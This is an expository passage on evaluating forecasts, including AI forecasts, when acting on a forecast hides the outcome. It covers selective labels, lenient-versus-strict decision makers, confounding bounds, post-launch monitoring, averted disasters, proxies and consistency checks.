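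One response is to fill in the missing outcomes with expert opinion. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes an earlier method that assumes a bad outcome wherever several decision makers consistently refuse. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) similarly uses experts' guesses about whether comatose patients would have recovered after cardiac arrest when their potential for recovery is uncertain, for instance because doctors withdrew life support. Evaluators can then compare the forecasts with these guesses, but if the experts share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment, an equally pessimistic AI will score well.

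Ignoring the missing outcomes can be worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes a case in which every applicant would repay, but the lender approves only one of two kinds, who make up 10% of the total. The model is too simple to raise its repayment forecast for one kind without lowering it for the other. Every approved loan is repaid, so retraining on those loans raises the forecast for the approved kind and lowers it for the other 90%, even though none of them has defaulted.

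### Strict and lenient decision makers

Randomness in an existing process can sometimes substitute for a deliberate random draw. For example, many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others, so whether a person is released depends partly on which judge they get.

Suppose two managers each get 500 of the high-risk cases at random, 250 from the riskier half and 250 from the safer half. The strict manager acts on all the riskier cases and leaves the safer ones alone, and 50 of those safer cases end in harm. The lenient manager leaves alone the safer cases and 100 of the riskier ones, and 110 of these 350 cases end in harm. The lenient manager's 100 additional untreated cases account for 60 additional harms, so an evaluator can infer that those cases had a 60% risk, even if nobody recorded which half they came from.

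That leaves 150 of the lenient manager's cases with unknown outcomes. The harm rate without action for all 500 cases is therefore between 22%, if none of the 150 would have ended in harm, and 52%, if all of them would have. The strict manager's cases would give a range of 10% to 60%. The AI's forecast of 40% beats the rival's 10% if the true rate is above 25%, which requires more than 15 harms among the 150 cases. That seems very likely, since 60 of the 100 extra cases ended in harm.

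*Leniency Designs* (2025) sets out two conditions for using such differences to measure the effect of a decision. Cases must be assigned to decision makers at random, and the choice of decision maker must affect the outcome only through that decision. The second condition fails if, for example, the lenient manager also gives better informal advice. Inferring the 60% risk also requires the lenient manager to leave alone every case that the strict one would. Real judges may not meet this third condition, since one may be harsher on drug charges and another on theft. The range of 22% to 52% doesn't depend on the third condition.

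Lakkaraju and colleagues test an algorithm on the people a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known. The algorithm "jails" those with the highest predicted risk until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. They then compare crime among the people the algorithm would have released with crime among those the stricter judge released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which also relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges, estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% with no change in jailing rates. This estimate comes from a simulation that assumes judges would follow the algorithm.

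D'Amour explains how the method that Ben-Michael and colleagues used in Dane County leaves fewer outcomes unknown than relying on the most lenient decision maker alone. If two groups of randomly assigned loan officers follow different rules, the evaluator can count repaid loans in whichever group has more repaid loans, and defaults in whichever group has more defaults. Nobody can both repay and default on the same loan, so the two counts can't overlap.

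### Bounds when a hidden cause is possible

Without a natural experiment, an evaluator can ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy assume a limit on how much risk can differ between cases with missing outcomes and observed cases with the same recorded facts, then calculate the best and worst possible results within that limit.

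In the example where managers left no notes, 24% of the 275 untreated cases ended in harm. Suppose the other 725 cases would have been at least as risky without action, but no more than twice as risky. The harm rate for the whole group without action would then be between 24% and 41%, a range that includes the true rate of 40%. The AI outranks the rival if the 725 cases were more than 1.08 times as risky as the untreated ones. This is easy to believe because managers were trying to act on the riskiest cases, so the auditor can rank the forecasters correctly without knowing the exact harm rate.

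Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 applications for personal loans at an Australian bank. About a third led to a loan, and 2% of those borrowers defaulted within five months. If no hidden cause affected both who got a loan and who defaulted, a credit score trained on these loans had a 63.7% chance of ranking a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter. If applicants without a loan could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default as similar borrowers, that chance was between 57.5% and 70.5%. The score would still be better than guessing, but perhaps only slightly.

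The score also had larger errors for applicants with below-average incomes. Rambachan and colleagues calculate that this difference could disappear only if applicants without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. Someone who knows the loan market can judge whether that is plausible.

Several papers from 2026 extend this approach. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, assume nothing about why outcomes are missing. Their method can sometimes find a decision rule that is more accurate than the current one for each of two groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and they have not yet applied the method to real data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) bounds the average loss in the worst cases instead of in all cases. It also ranks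 the missing outcomes by how much each would narrow the bounds relative to its cost, which could help an organisation that can withhold only a few forecasts.

### Monitoring after launch

A hospital that uses an AI every day also needs to know quickly if the AI's forecasts get worse. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to detect this for an algorithm that predicts readmission within 30 days. Clinicians see the forecast and decide whether to book a follow-up appointment. The monitoring software keeps a running total of how far the forecasts fall short of a standard and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

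| Standard | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of "yes" and "no" predictions | Easy to understand | Can miss a decline in one group of patients |
| The same accuracy within each group | Can reveal a decline in a chosen group | Needs more data, and someone has to choose the right groups |
| No forecasts that are too extreme for any group | Needs no weights | An alarm may mean that the forecasts were never well calibrated |

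Each standard can use either ordinary records or data from patients whose follow-up the hospital randomised, which makes six options. Feng and colleagues also included a naive option that ignored the effect of follow-up. They simulated 4,000 patients and made the risk of readmission rise after the 500th.

The naive option was the fastest to raise an alarm when the risk rose for everyone, partly because successful follow-up had already made the algorithm look worse before the risk changed. In other simulations, it was among the slowest. Of the other options, checking for extreme forecasts was consistently the most likely to detect the change.

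Randomising follow-up sped up detection when the risk rose for patients with an appointment, but slowed it when the risk rose for patients without one, because ordinary records already contained more of those patients. These simulations assumed that the records included everything about the patients that influenced the clinicians. If the records left out one of those influences, the options based on ordinary records could do much worse.

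Ansari and colleagues object to random withholding and propose another method for tools whose warnings prompt treatment. It estimates how many more patients receive treatment because of the tool and how much the treatment helps, then uses both estimates to calculate how many harms the tool prevented.

Suppose that before the AI arrived, managers acted on 200 of the 1,000 high-risk cases, and now they act on all of them. Acting lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, so managers used to prevent 60 harms a year and now prevent 300. The AI led managers to prevent the extra 240. Adding these to the 100 recorded harms gives 340, or 34% of the group, which is the correct baseline rate.

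Ansari and colleagues first show how large the problem could be. They took data from a real model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate, and added simulated treatments that prevented some patients from deteriorating. The model's forecasts stayed the same, but its chance of ranking a patient who deteriorated above one who didn't, originally 86%, fell to as low as 24%.

They then tested the method on a million simulated patients. When the tool raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the recorded share of warnings that came true was about 65% too low. The corrected figures closely matched the true values. But the simulated clinicians never used private information when deciding whom to treat, so the tests don't show how well the method works when there is unmeasured confounding.

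They show that this error equals the error in the estimated effect of treatment, multiplied by the number of extra treatments per warning. If the evaluator in the example thought that acting lowered the risk by 20 points instead of 30, the estimated baseline rate would be too low by 10 × 800 / 1,000 = 8 points. The error almost disappears if the tool changes who gets treatment but not how many people do, as when an intensive care unit is always full. The method also assumes that the tool influences staff only through its warnings and makes one yes-or-no prediction per patient.

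### Testing the assumptions

An evaluator can check positivity directly by comparing the estimated propensities of the cases that staff left alone with those of the cases they acted on. If many of the cases they acted on have propensities close to zero, positivity may not hold. Feng and colleagues suggest giving such cases less weight or leaving them out, which makes the estimate more stable but means that it no longer covers every case.

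Nobody can prove from the records alone that there is no hidden cause, but an evaluator can gauge how much one might matter by leaving out each recorded fact in turn. In the worked example, leaving out the managers' notes changes the estimate from 40% to 24%. An unrecorded fact of similar importance could distort the result just as much. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) tests its method similarly, by varying how much of the information that determined selection is available. The method's estimates improved with more information but were still good with only a little.

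Another test is whether the records reproduce a known treatment effect. Before assessing their heart-risk models, Boyer and colleagues used the same study to imitate a trial of statins and compared the results with those of real randomised trials. If the results disagree, the records probably lack something important. If they agree, the recorded facts may be enough to correct for who took statins, though results can also agree because errors cancel out.

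The most direct test is to withhold a few forecasts at random and check whether the results match the estimate. If the organisation in the example withheld 50 high-risk forecasts, about 20 of those cases (40%) would end in harm, with a 95% interval of 26% to 54%. That would be enough to reject the 24% estimate from records without notes, but withholding the forecasts would lead to about 13 extra harms. The sample would be too small to distinguish 40% from 30%, so agreement with it would rule out only large errors. A comparison of this kind showed that reweighting had failed at Monedo.

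### When staff obey nearly every warning

Feng and colleagues point out that positivity is more likely to fail as an algorithm gets more accurate. If staff learn to trust the algorithm, they leave fewer of its high-risk cases alone.

Suppose managers act on 990 of the 1,000 high-risk cases and 3 of the other 10 end in harm. Those 10 are unlikely to be typical, since managers must have had some reason to ignore the warning. Without further assumptions, the harm rate if nobody had acted could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.3%. Weighting the 10 cases by 100 would give an estimate of 30%, but that figure would mostly reflect why managers made those exceptions.

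Besides checking the low-risk forecasts, evaluators can still use the records to check a conditional forecast of "10% if acted on" and to see whether the harm rate after action is rising. But the records can't show whether the risk without action was 40%, or whether acting helped.

To tell whether the AI outranks the rival, the organisation needs evidence from elsewhere about how well the action works. If 10% of the high-risk cases end in harm after the action, the AI outranks the rival only if the risk without the action was above 25%, which means the action must cut the risk by more than 60%. A randomised trial of the action could show whether it does, without withholding any of the AI's forecasts, provided the action works as well for these cases as it did for the people in the trial.

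## One-off and high-stakes forecasts

A health agency that believes a warning of a deadly epidemic will act on it wherever it can. It won't leave a random share of districts unwarned, because too many people might die. Even if it did, infections would spread between districts, so the unwarned ones wouldn't show what happens when nobody acts. Forecasts of wars and financial crises have the same problem. If the response works, the evaluator sees only that the crisis didn't happen, and has no comparable case in which nobody acted.

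### How little an averted disaster proves

Suppose a forecaster warns of ten different disasters, giving each a 90% risk if nobody acts. Governments act every time, and none of the ten happens. A sceptic believes that each risk was only 1% to begin with. Suppose also that action cuts any risk to a tenth of what it was. The remaining risk was then 9% each time if the forecaster was right and 0.1% if the sceptic was right. The chance of ten quiet outcomes is

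0.91¹⁰ = 0.39 if the forecaster was right, and 0.999¹⁰ = 0.99 if the sceptic was right.

A single quiet outcome favours the sceptic by 1.1 to 1, so the ten together favour the sceptic by only about 2.5 to 1. Someone who began with even odds should still give the forecaster a 28% chance of being right. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 32 quiet outcomes. If nobody had acted, one quiet outcome would have favoured the sceptic by 9.9 to 1.

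A disaster that happens despite the response is much stronger evidence. It is 90 times as likely if the forecaster was right (9%) as if the sceptic was (0.1%). One disaster and nine quiet outcomes would favour the forecaster by about 39 to 1.

These figures depend on how well the action works. If an evaluator thinks the action is equally likely to cut the risk to a tenth of its original level or to do nothing, the ten quiet outcomes favour the sceptic by about 4.9 to 1. This is because ten quiet outcomes would be almost impossible if the risk was 90% and the action was useless. A quiet year is therefore stronger evidence of a false alarm when the response was weak.

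### What evaluators can check instead

| Substitute | What it can refute | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a conditional forecast for the action taken | The forecast of what happens after the response | The risk without the response |
| Short-range forecasts | The estimate of how fast things are changing now | The later course of events |
| Forecasts of a proxy | The forecaster's reading of the early evidence | The link between the proxy and the disaster |
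| Consistency between related forecasts | A set of forecasts that can't all be right | Whether a consistent set is right |
| A record on smaller decisions | The forecaster's skill on those decisions | Whether the skill carries over to graver ones |

### Scoring the scenario that came true

An evaluator can check only the half of a conditional forecast that matches what governments did, and a single yes-or-no outcome is weak evidence even about that half. The evaluator can learn more from a conditional forecast that covers many places and weeks.

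The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub produced forecasts of this kind. From December 2020 it brought together teams of researchers to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths up to a year ahead. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed the 14 rounds of projections the hub released between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round covered four scenarios, which usually combined two assumptions about one uncertainty, such as high or low vaccine uptake, with two about another, such as how easily a new variant would spread.

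No scenario matched reality exactly, so Howerton and colleagues first checked whether reality fell between the two assumptions in each pair. They had enough data to check 19 of the 28 pairs, and it did in 14 of those 19.

They then had to separate bad assumptions from bad modelling. For each round, they scored only the projections from the scenario whose assumptions had turned out closest to reality, or from two scenarios if they couldn't tell which was closer. If a variant that no scenario had anticipated became dominant, they discarded the rest of the round. This happened in half of the rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projections. In total, they scored 31% of all combinations of scenario and week.

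The evaluators were right to choose scenarios by their assumptions, because choosing by how well the projections fitted would have given the hub four chances to be right. They accept that choosing afterwards still favours the hub over forecasters who had to commit to one future. Discarding the weeks after a surprise is fair to the modellers, but officials who relied on the projections at the time couldn't know which weeks to ignore. The scores therefore show how good the projections were when their assumptions roughly held, not how useful they were.

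The hub combined the teams' projections into one. Its 95% intervals contained about 79% of the recorded figures, so it was overconfident, but much less so than a typical team, whose intervals contained about 40%. Its errors were 39% to 58% smaller than those of a model that assumed current levels would continue, but 41% to 104% larger than those of forecasts made four weeks ahead, which could use newer data. Warnings matter most before an increase, and the combined projection correctly identified only 24% of increases.

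Howerton and colleagues also tested their own method. If the modelling was sound and they had correctly identified the most realistic scenarios, projections based on those scenarios should have scored best. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, projections based on less realistic assumptions scored better, which suggests that the hub was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. The hub's projections also missed both the timing and the size of the Delta wave, even though its assumptions about how easily the variant would spread were about right.

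The evaluation doesn't show whether the hub was right about the effects of interventions. Officials used its projections when deciding whom to offer booster vaccines. That decision depended on the difference between a future with boosters and one without, and only one of those happened. Howerton and colleagues also lacked good data on how closely people followed measures such as distancing. If a frightening projection made people more careful, the resulting fall in cases would have counted as an error in the projection.

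They suggest that rerunning the models with corrected assumptions might be a better test of the modelling. Nobody would have to choose the closest scenario, as long as nothing else in the models was changed after the outcome was known. The rerun still wouldn't test the forecast for the future that didn't happen.

### Short-range forecasts

Short-range forecasts, such as the Covid-19 ones mentioned earlier, resolve before the response has much effect. Suppose new measures take two weeks to reduce hospital admissions. One forecaster expects admissions to double every week, and another expects them to grow by 60% a week. After two weeks, the first expects four times as many admissions and the second about 2.6 times as many, so the record will soon show which is more accurate. But a short-range record can't show who is right when two forecasters agree about the next two weeks and disagree about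 whether the epidemic will peak next month or go on to infect half the population.

In a financial crisis, even a forecast for the next day may change the outcome, because a warning that a bank is about to fail can lead customers to withdraw their money within hours.

Accuracy also tends to fall as forecasts reach further ahead. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 24 AI models by asking them about simulated worlds. The researchers paused a simulation, gave the models a written report on it, and then ran the simulation forward from that point 1,000 times to estimate the true probability of each event. In a city-building game, the models' average error on numerical questions was almost 80% higher for forecasts ten game years ahead than for forecasts three game years ahead.

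### Forecasts of a proxy

A proxy is something the evaluator can observe in place of the outcome. A good proxy is a part of the forecast that people's response can't affect. For example, evacuating a coast saves lives but doesn't change the hurricane's path, so an evaluator can score the forecast of the path in the usual way, but not the forecast of how many people would have died without the evacuation.

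*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes paying forecasters for how well they predict a proxy. Suppose a company has to choose between two products and has private evidence about them, such as the result of a confidential market test. It asks experts to forecast that result and pays them for accuracy. Because their pay doesn't depend on which product the company launches, they have no reason to steer the choice, and the company never has to pick the worse product at random to keep them honest.

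The company must be able to verify the proxy, which must correlate with success. Wang and Pfeiffer also assume that the experts' evidence and the company's are independent once one knows whether a product would succeed. A company without its own evidence could pay one expert a share of the profits to provide some, or check two experts' evidence against each other.

In their simulations, the evidence was correct two-thirds of the time. Suppose an evaluator observes an equally accurate proxy for each of the ten disasters before governments respond. The proxy is positive two times in three if the disaster would happen without action, and one time in three if it wouldn't. The forecaster who gave each disaster a 90% risk should expect a positive result 63% of the time, and the sceptic should expect one 34% of the time. If three of the ten proxies are positive, they favour the sceptic by about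 9.5 to 1. If six are positive, they favour the forecaster by about 4 to 1. In either case, the proxies are stronger evidence than the fact that none of the ten disasters happened.

It is hard to know that the proxy is right two-thirds of the time. Wang and Pfeiffer's simulated decision maker learned how to use the forecasts by seeing how its choices turned out over many rounds, which nobody can do with a disaster that happens once. Everyone may also share the same mistaken theory. Experts who believe that troop movements always precede an invasion may forecast troop movements very well and still be wrong about whether an invasion will happen.

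### Consistency between forecasts

Some sets of forecasts can't all be right, whatever happens. A forecaster who gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election must be wrong about at least one, and a gambler could guarantee a profit by betting against both at those odds. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applies ten checks to AI models' forecasts and uses the size of such profits to measure how inconsistent they are.

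One of the checks, whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other, applies directly to disasters. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a disaster at 90% if nobody acts and 9% if governments act, and the chance that they act at 80%. The overall risk should then be 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 90%, or about 25%. If the same forecaster puts the overall risk at 10%, at least one of the four figures is wrong. The sum works only if "if nobody acts" means "if we learn that nobody acted", so the evaluator has to word the questions carefully. A government's failure to act may be a sign that it knows the danger is small, so the risk may be lower in that case than if a worried government were prevented from acting.

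The sceptic could pass the same check with risks of 1% and 0.1% and an overall risk of 0.28%. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that someone certain of a single absurd outcome is perfectly consistent.

Consistent models tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for related forecasts about share prices, and the ranking by consistency was close to the ranking by accuracy (a correlation of 0.91). Paleka and colleagues found that the relationship depends on which kind of consistency is checked. Inconsistency about conditional probabilities was strongly correlated with worse Brier scores in both their sets of questions (0.92 and 0.71). For violations of the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite must sum to 100%, the correlation was 0.60 in one set and −0.36 in the other.

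Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove inconsistencies, the adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment but were not reliably more accurate. Consistency and accuracy are probably correlated because better models are better at both. If developers started training models to pass these checks, passing would become weaker evidence of accuracy.

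### From small cases to grave ones

An organisation may be willing to withhold an AI's forecasts about less serious matters and use their accuracy to judge its forecasts about more serious ones. For example, a health agency might withhold an AI's forecasts of seasonal flu admissions from a random share of hospitals. If those forecasts prove very accurate, the agency could take that into account when the AI later puts the risk of a deadly pandemic at 90% if nobody acts.

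How much the agency should trust the AI's 90% forecast depends on whether skill at forecasting flu carries over to pandemics. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 60% chance that the skill carries over, and that if it doesn't, the forecast is uninformative and the risk is 5%. The agency's estimate should then be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5% = 56%. Another thousand accurate flu forecasts would hardly change this estimate, because they would only add evidence about flu. But 56% is easily enough to justify acting. Even if the agency thought there was only a 10% chance that the skill carried over, its estimate would still be 13.5%. An organisation can therefore have good reason to act on a forecast without being able to show that the forecaster is accurate.

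The skill carries over only if the forecaster is well calibrated at the probabilities that matter for grave events, which are often very low. Calibration at such low probabilities is hard to check even with ordinary cases. By the earlier formula for holdout size, measuring a 1% risk to within one percentage point takes about 380 baseline outcomes, and measuring a 0.1% risk to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 3,800. The Brier score also helps little, because someone who gives a 0% chance to events that happen 1% of the time scores only 0.0001 worse, on average, than someone who gives the correct figure.

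Lee and colleagues found that AI models were poorly calibrated on rare events. In the city-building game, all 24 models overestimated the chance of events that happened in at most 5% of replays. The models' average forecasts for these events ranged from 5% to 30%, but the true average was 1.5%. In a strategy game, nine models beat a simple average on rare events, but they were the ones that gave low forecasts in general, which made them less accurate on more likely events. Choosing a forecaster by its record on ordinary questions could therefore mean choosing a worse one for rare events. Lee and colleagues ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where possible, so the models might do better at higher settings.

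Another danger is that people can often score well on ordinary questions by assuming that little will change, an assumption that fails when a disaster happens. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have been resolved. Individual participants failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not occur.

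The tournament also shows that forecasters who are usually accurate can do badly when a field changes quickly. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July of that year.

Participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Nobody yet knows who was right about 2100, so the more accurate participants may still prove better at those forecasts too. The participants' scores may also have been too similar to reveal a relationship. Still, comparing the two sides' records in this tournament would not settle a disagreement about catastrophic risk.

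AI models' results in forecasting contests have the same limitation. One system has ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions from prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute considers such questions a better test of judgement about novel events than questions drawn from statistical series. This ranking is good evidence of broad skill, but the questions resolve fairly quickly.

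### Can AI models forecast the effect of acting?

A forecaster that predicts outcomes well may still predict poorly how much a government's response would change them. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on two real trials of ways to encourage Covid-19 vaccination, in Sweden and rural Ghana. After training on a fifth of each trial's data, four models predicted the vaccination rate in most of the trial groups to within sampling error. But their forecasts of how much each intervention had changed that rate were not demonstrably better than assuming no effect. In Sweden, a payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points, while models trained only on the sample from that trial predicted an increase of between 1.6 and 2.8 points.

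Batistoni and colleagues explain that an effect of 5 percentage points changes the Brier score by only about 0.002, so a model can score well while learning almost nothing about what an intervention does. An AI with an excellent record of forecasting outcomes under normal policies may likewise know almost nothing about an intervention's effects. The trials were noisy and the models were well behind today's best, so the results don't show that current models can't forecast such effects.

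Other tests have been more encouraging. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gave models the plans of economics experiments and asked them to predict the effects directly instead of simulating each participant. It scored the predictions on 39 papers whose results came out after the models' training data ended. They were much more accurate than assuming no effect or the average effect in other papers.

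In simulated epidemics, Lee and colleagues asked models how many people would be infected if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models in the comparison did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better than less capable ones. But without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the same information. In the strategy game, the models could revise their forecasts after learning a new fact about the future. When the fact mattered, they usually revised in the right direction, but they misjudged the size of the change so often that their forecasts were no better on average. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), an earlier paper on the same benchmark, describes a pilot in which one model's forecasts became much worse when it was told about a real intervention in the game, but hardly changed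 when it was told about a meaningless one.

Models may also be too easily swayed by what people tell them. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) asked four models about the effects of 40 real policies. On questions where the answer could be an increase, a decrease or no significant change, GPT-5.2 was right 94% of the time and the older GPT-4.1 52% of the time. The studies of these policies were well known and probably in the training data, so this is weak evidence about new policies. Adding a made-up consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect cut the four models' combined accuracy on these questions from 72% to 34%. In a real crisis, a model is likely to read many confident claims about what will work.

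Even fewer studies test forecasts of how people will respond to an AI's own actions. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) audited 113 works and found only two that directly scored such forecasts. Both assigned the system's actions at random, and neither used a large language model.

### What would support the step

An evaluator can check whether a forecaster's errors grow with the event's severity. For example, a health agency could compare an AI's forecasts for outbreaks of ten, a hundred and a thousand infections. If the AI is well calibrated at every size, that is some reason to trust it on a larger outbreak. If it underestimates outbreaks more as they get larger, the agency should expect it to underestimate a pandemic too. The agency would need outcomes from cases in which nobody could respond in time, and these are scarcer for larger outbreaks.

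Old records can supply some of the outcomes needed to check forecasts. Lee and colleagues found that models set the upper end of their forecasts too low in a strategy game. At most a quarter of outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated 75th percentile, but 56% did at 150 turns ahead. They then looked for the same error in American measles data from 1928 to 1962, almost all from before the vaccine. At 20 weeks ahead, 82% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile. An error that appears in both a game and a real disease is likely to be general, and it would be dangerous in a pandemic because planners use the upper end of a forecast to decide how many hospital beds they might need. Although a fault can carry over from simulated to real forecasts, no one has yet tested whether training on simulated worlds would also improve real forecasts.

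Another approach is to break a disaster into steps that happen more often. Suppose a national blackout requires a major power line to fail, which happens in 10% of years, and the backup to fail too, which happens in 10% of tests. An evaluator can check a forecaster's figures for both and multiply them to get a 1% risk of a blackout each year. But if the storms that bring down the line also damage the backup, the backup might fail half the time when it's needed, and the risk would be 5%. Checking each step separately wouldn't reveal this, so the evaluator would also need to know how often the backup fails during those storms.
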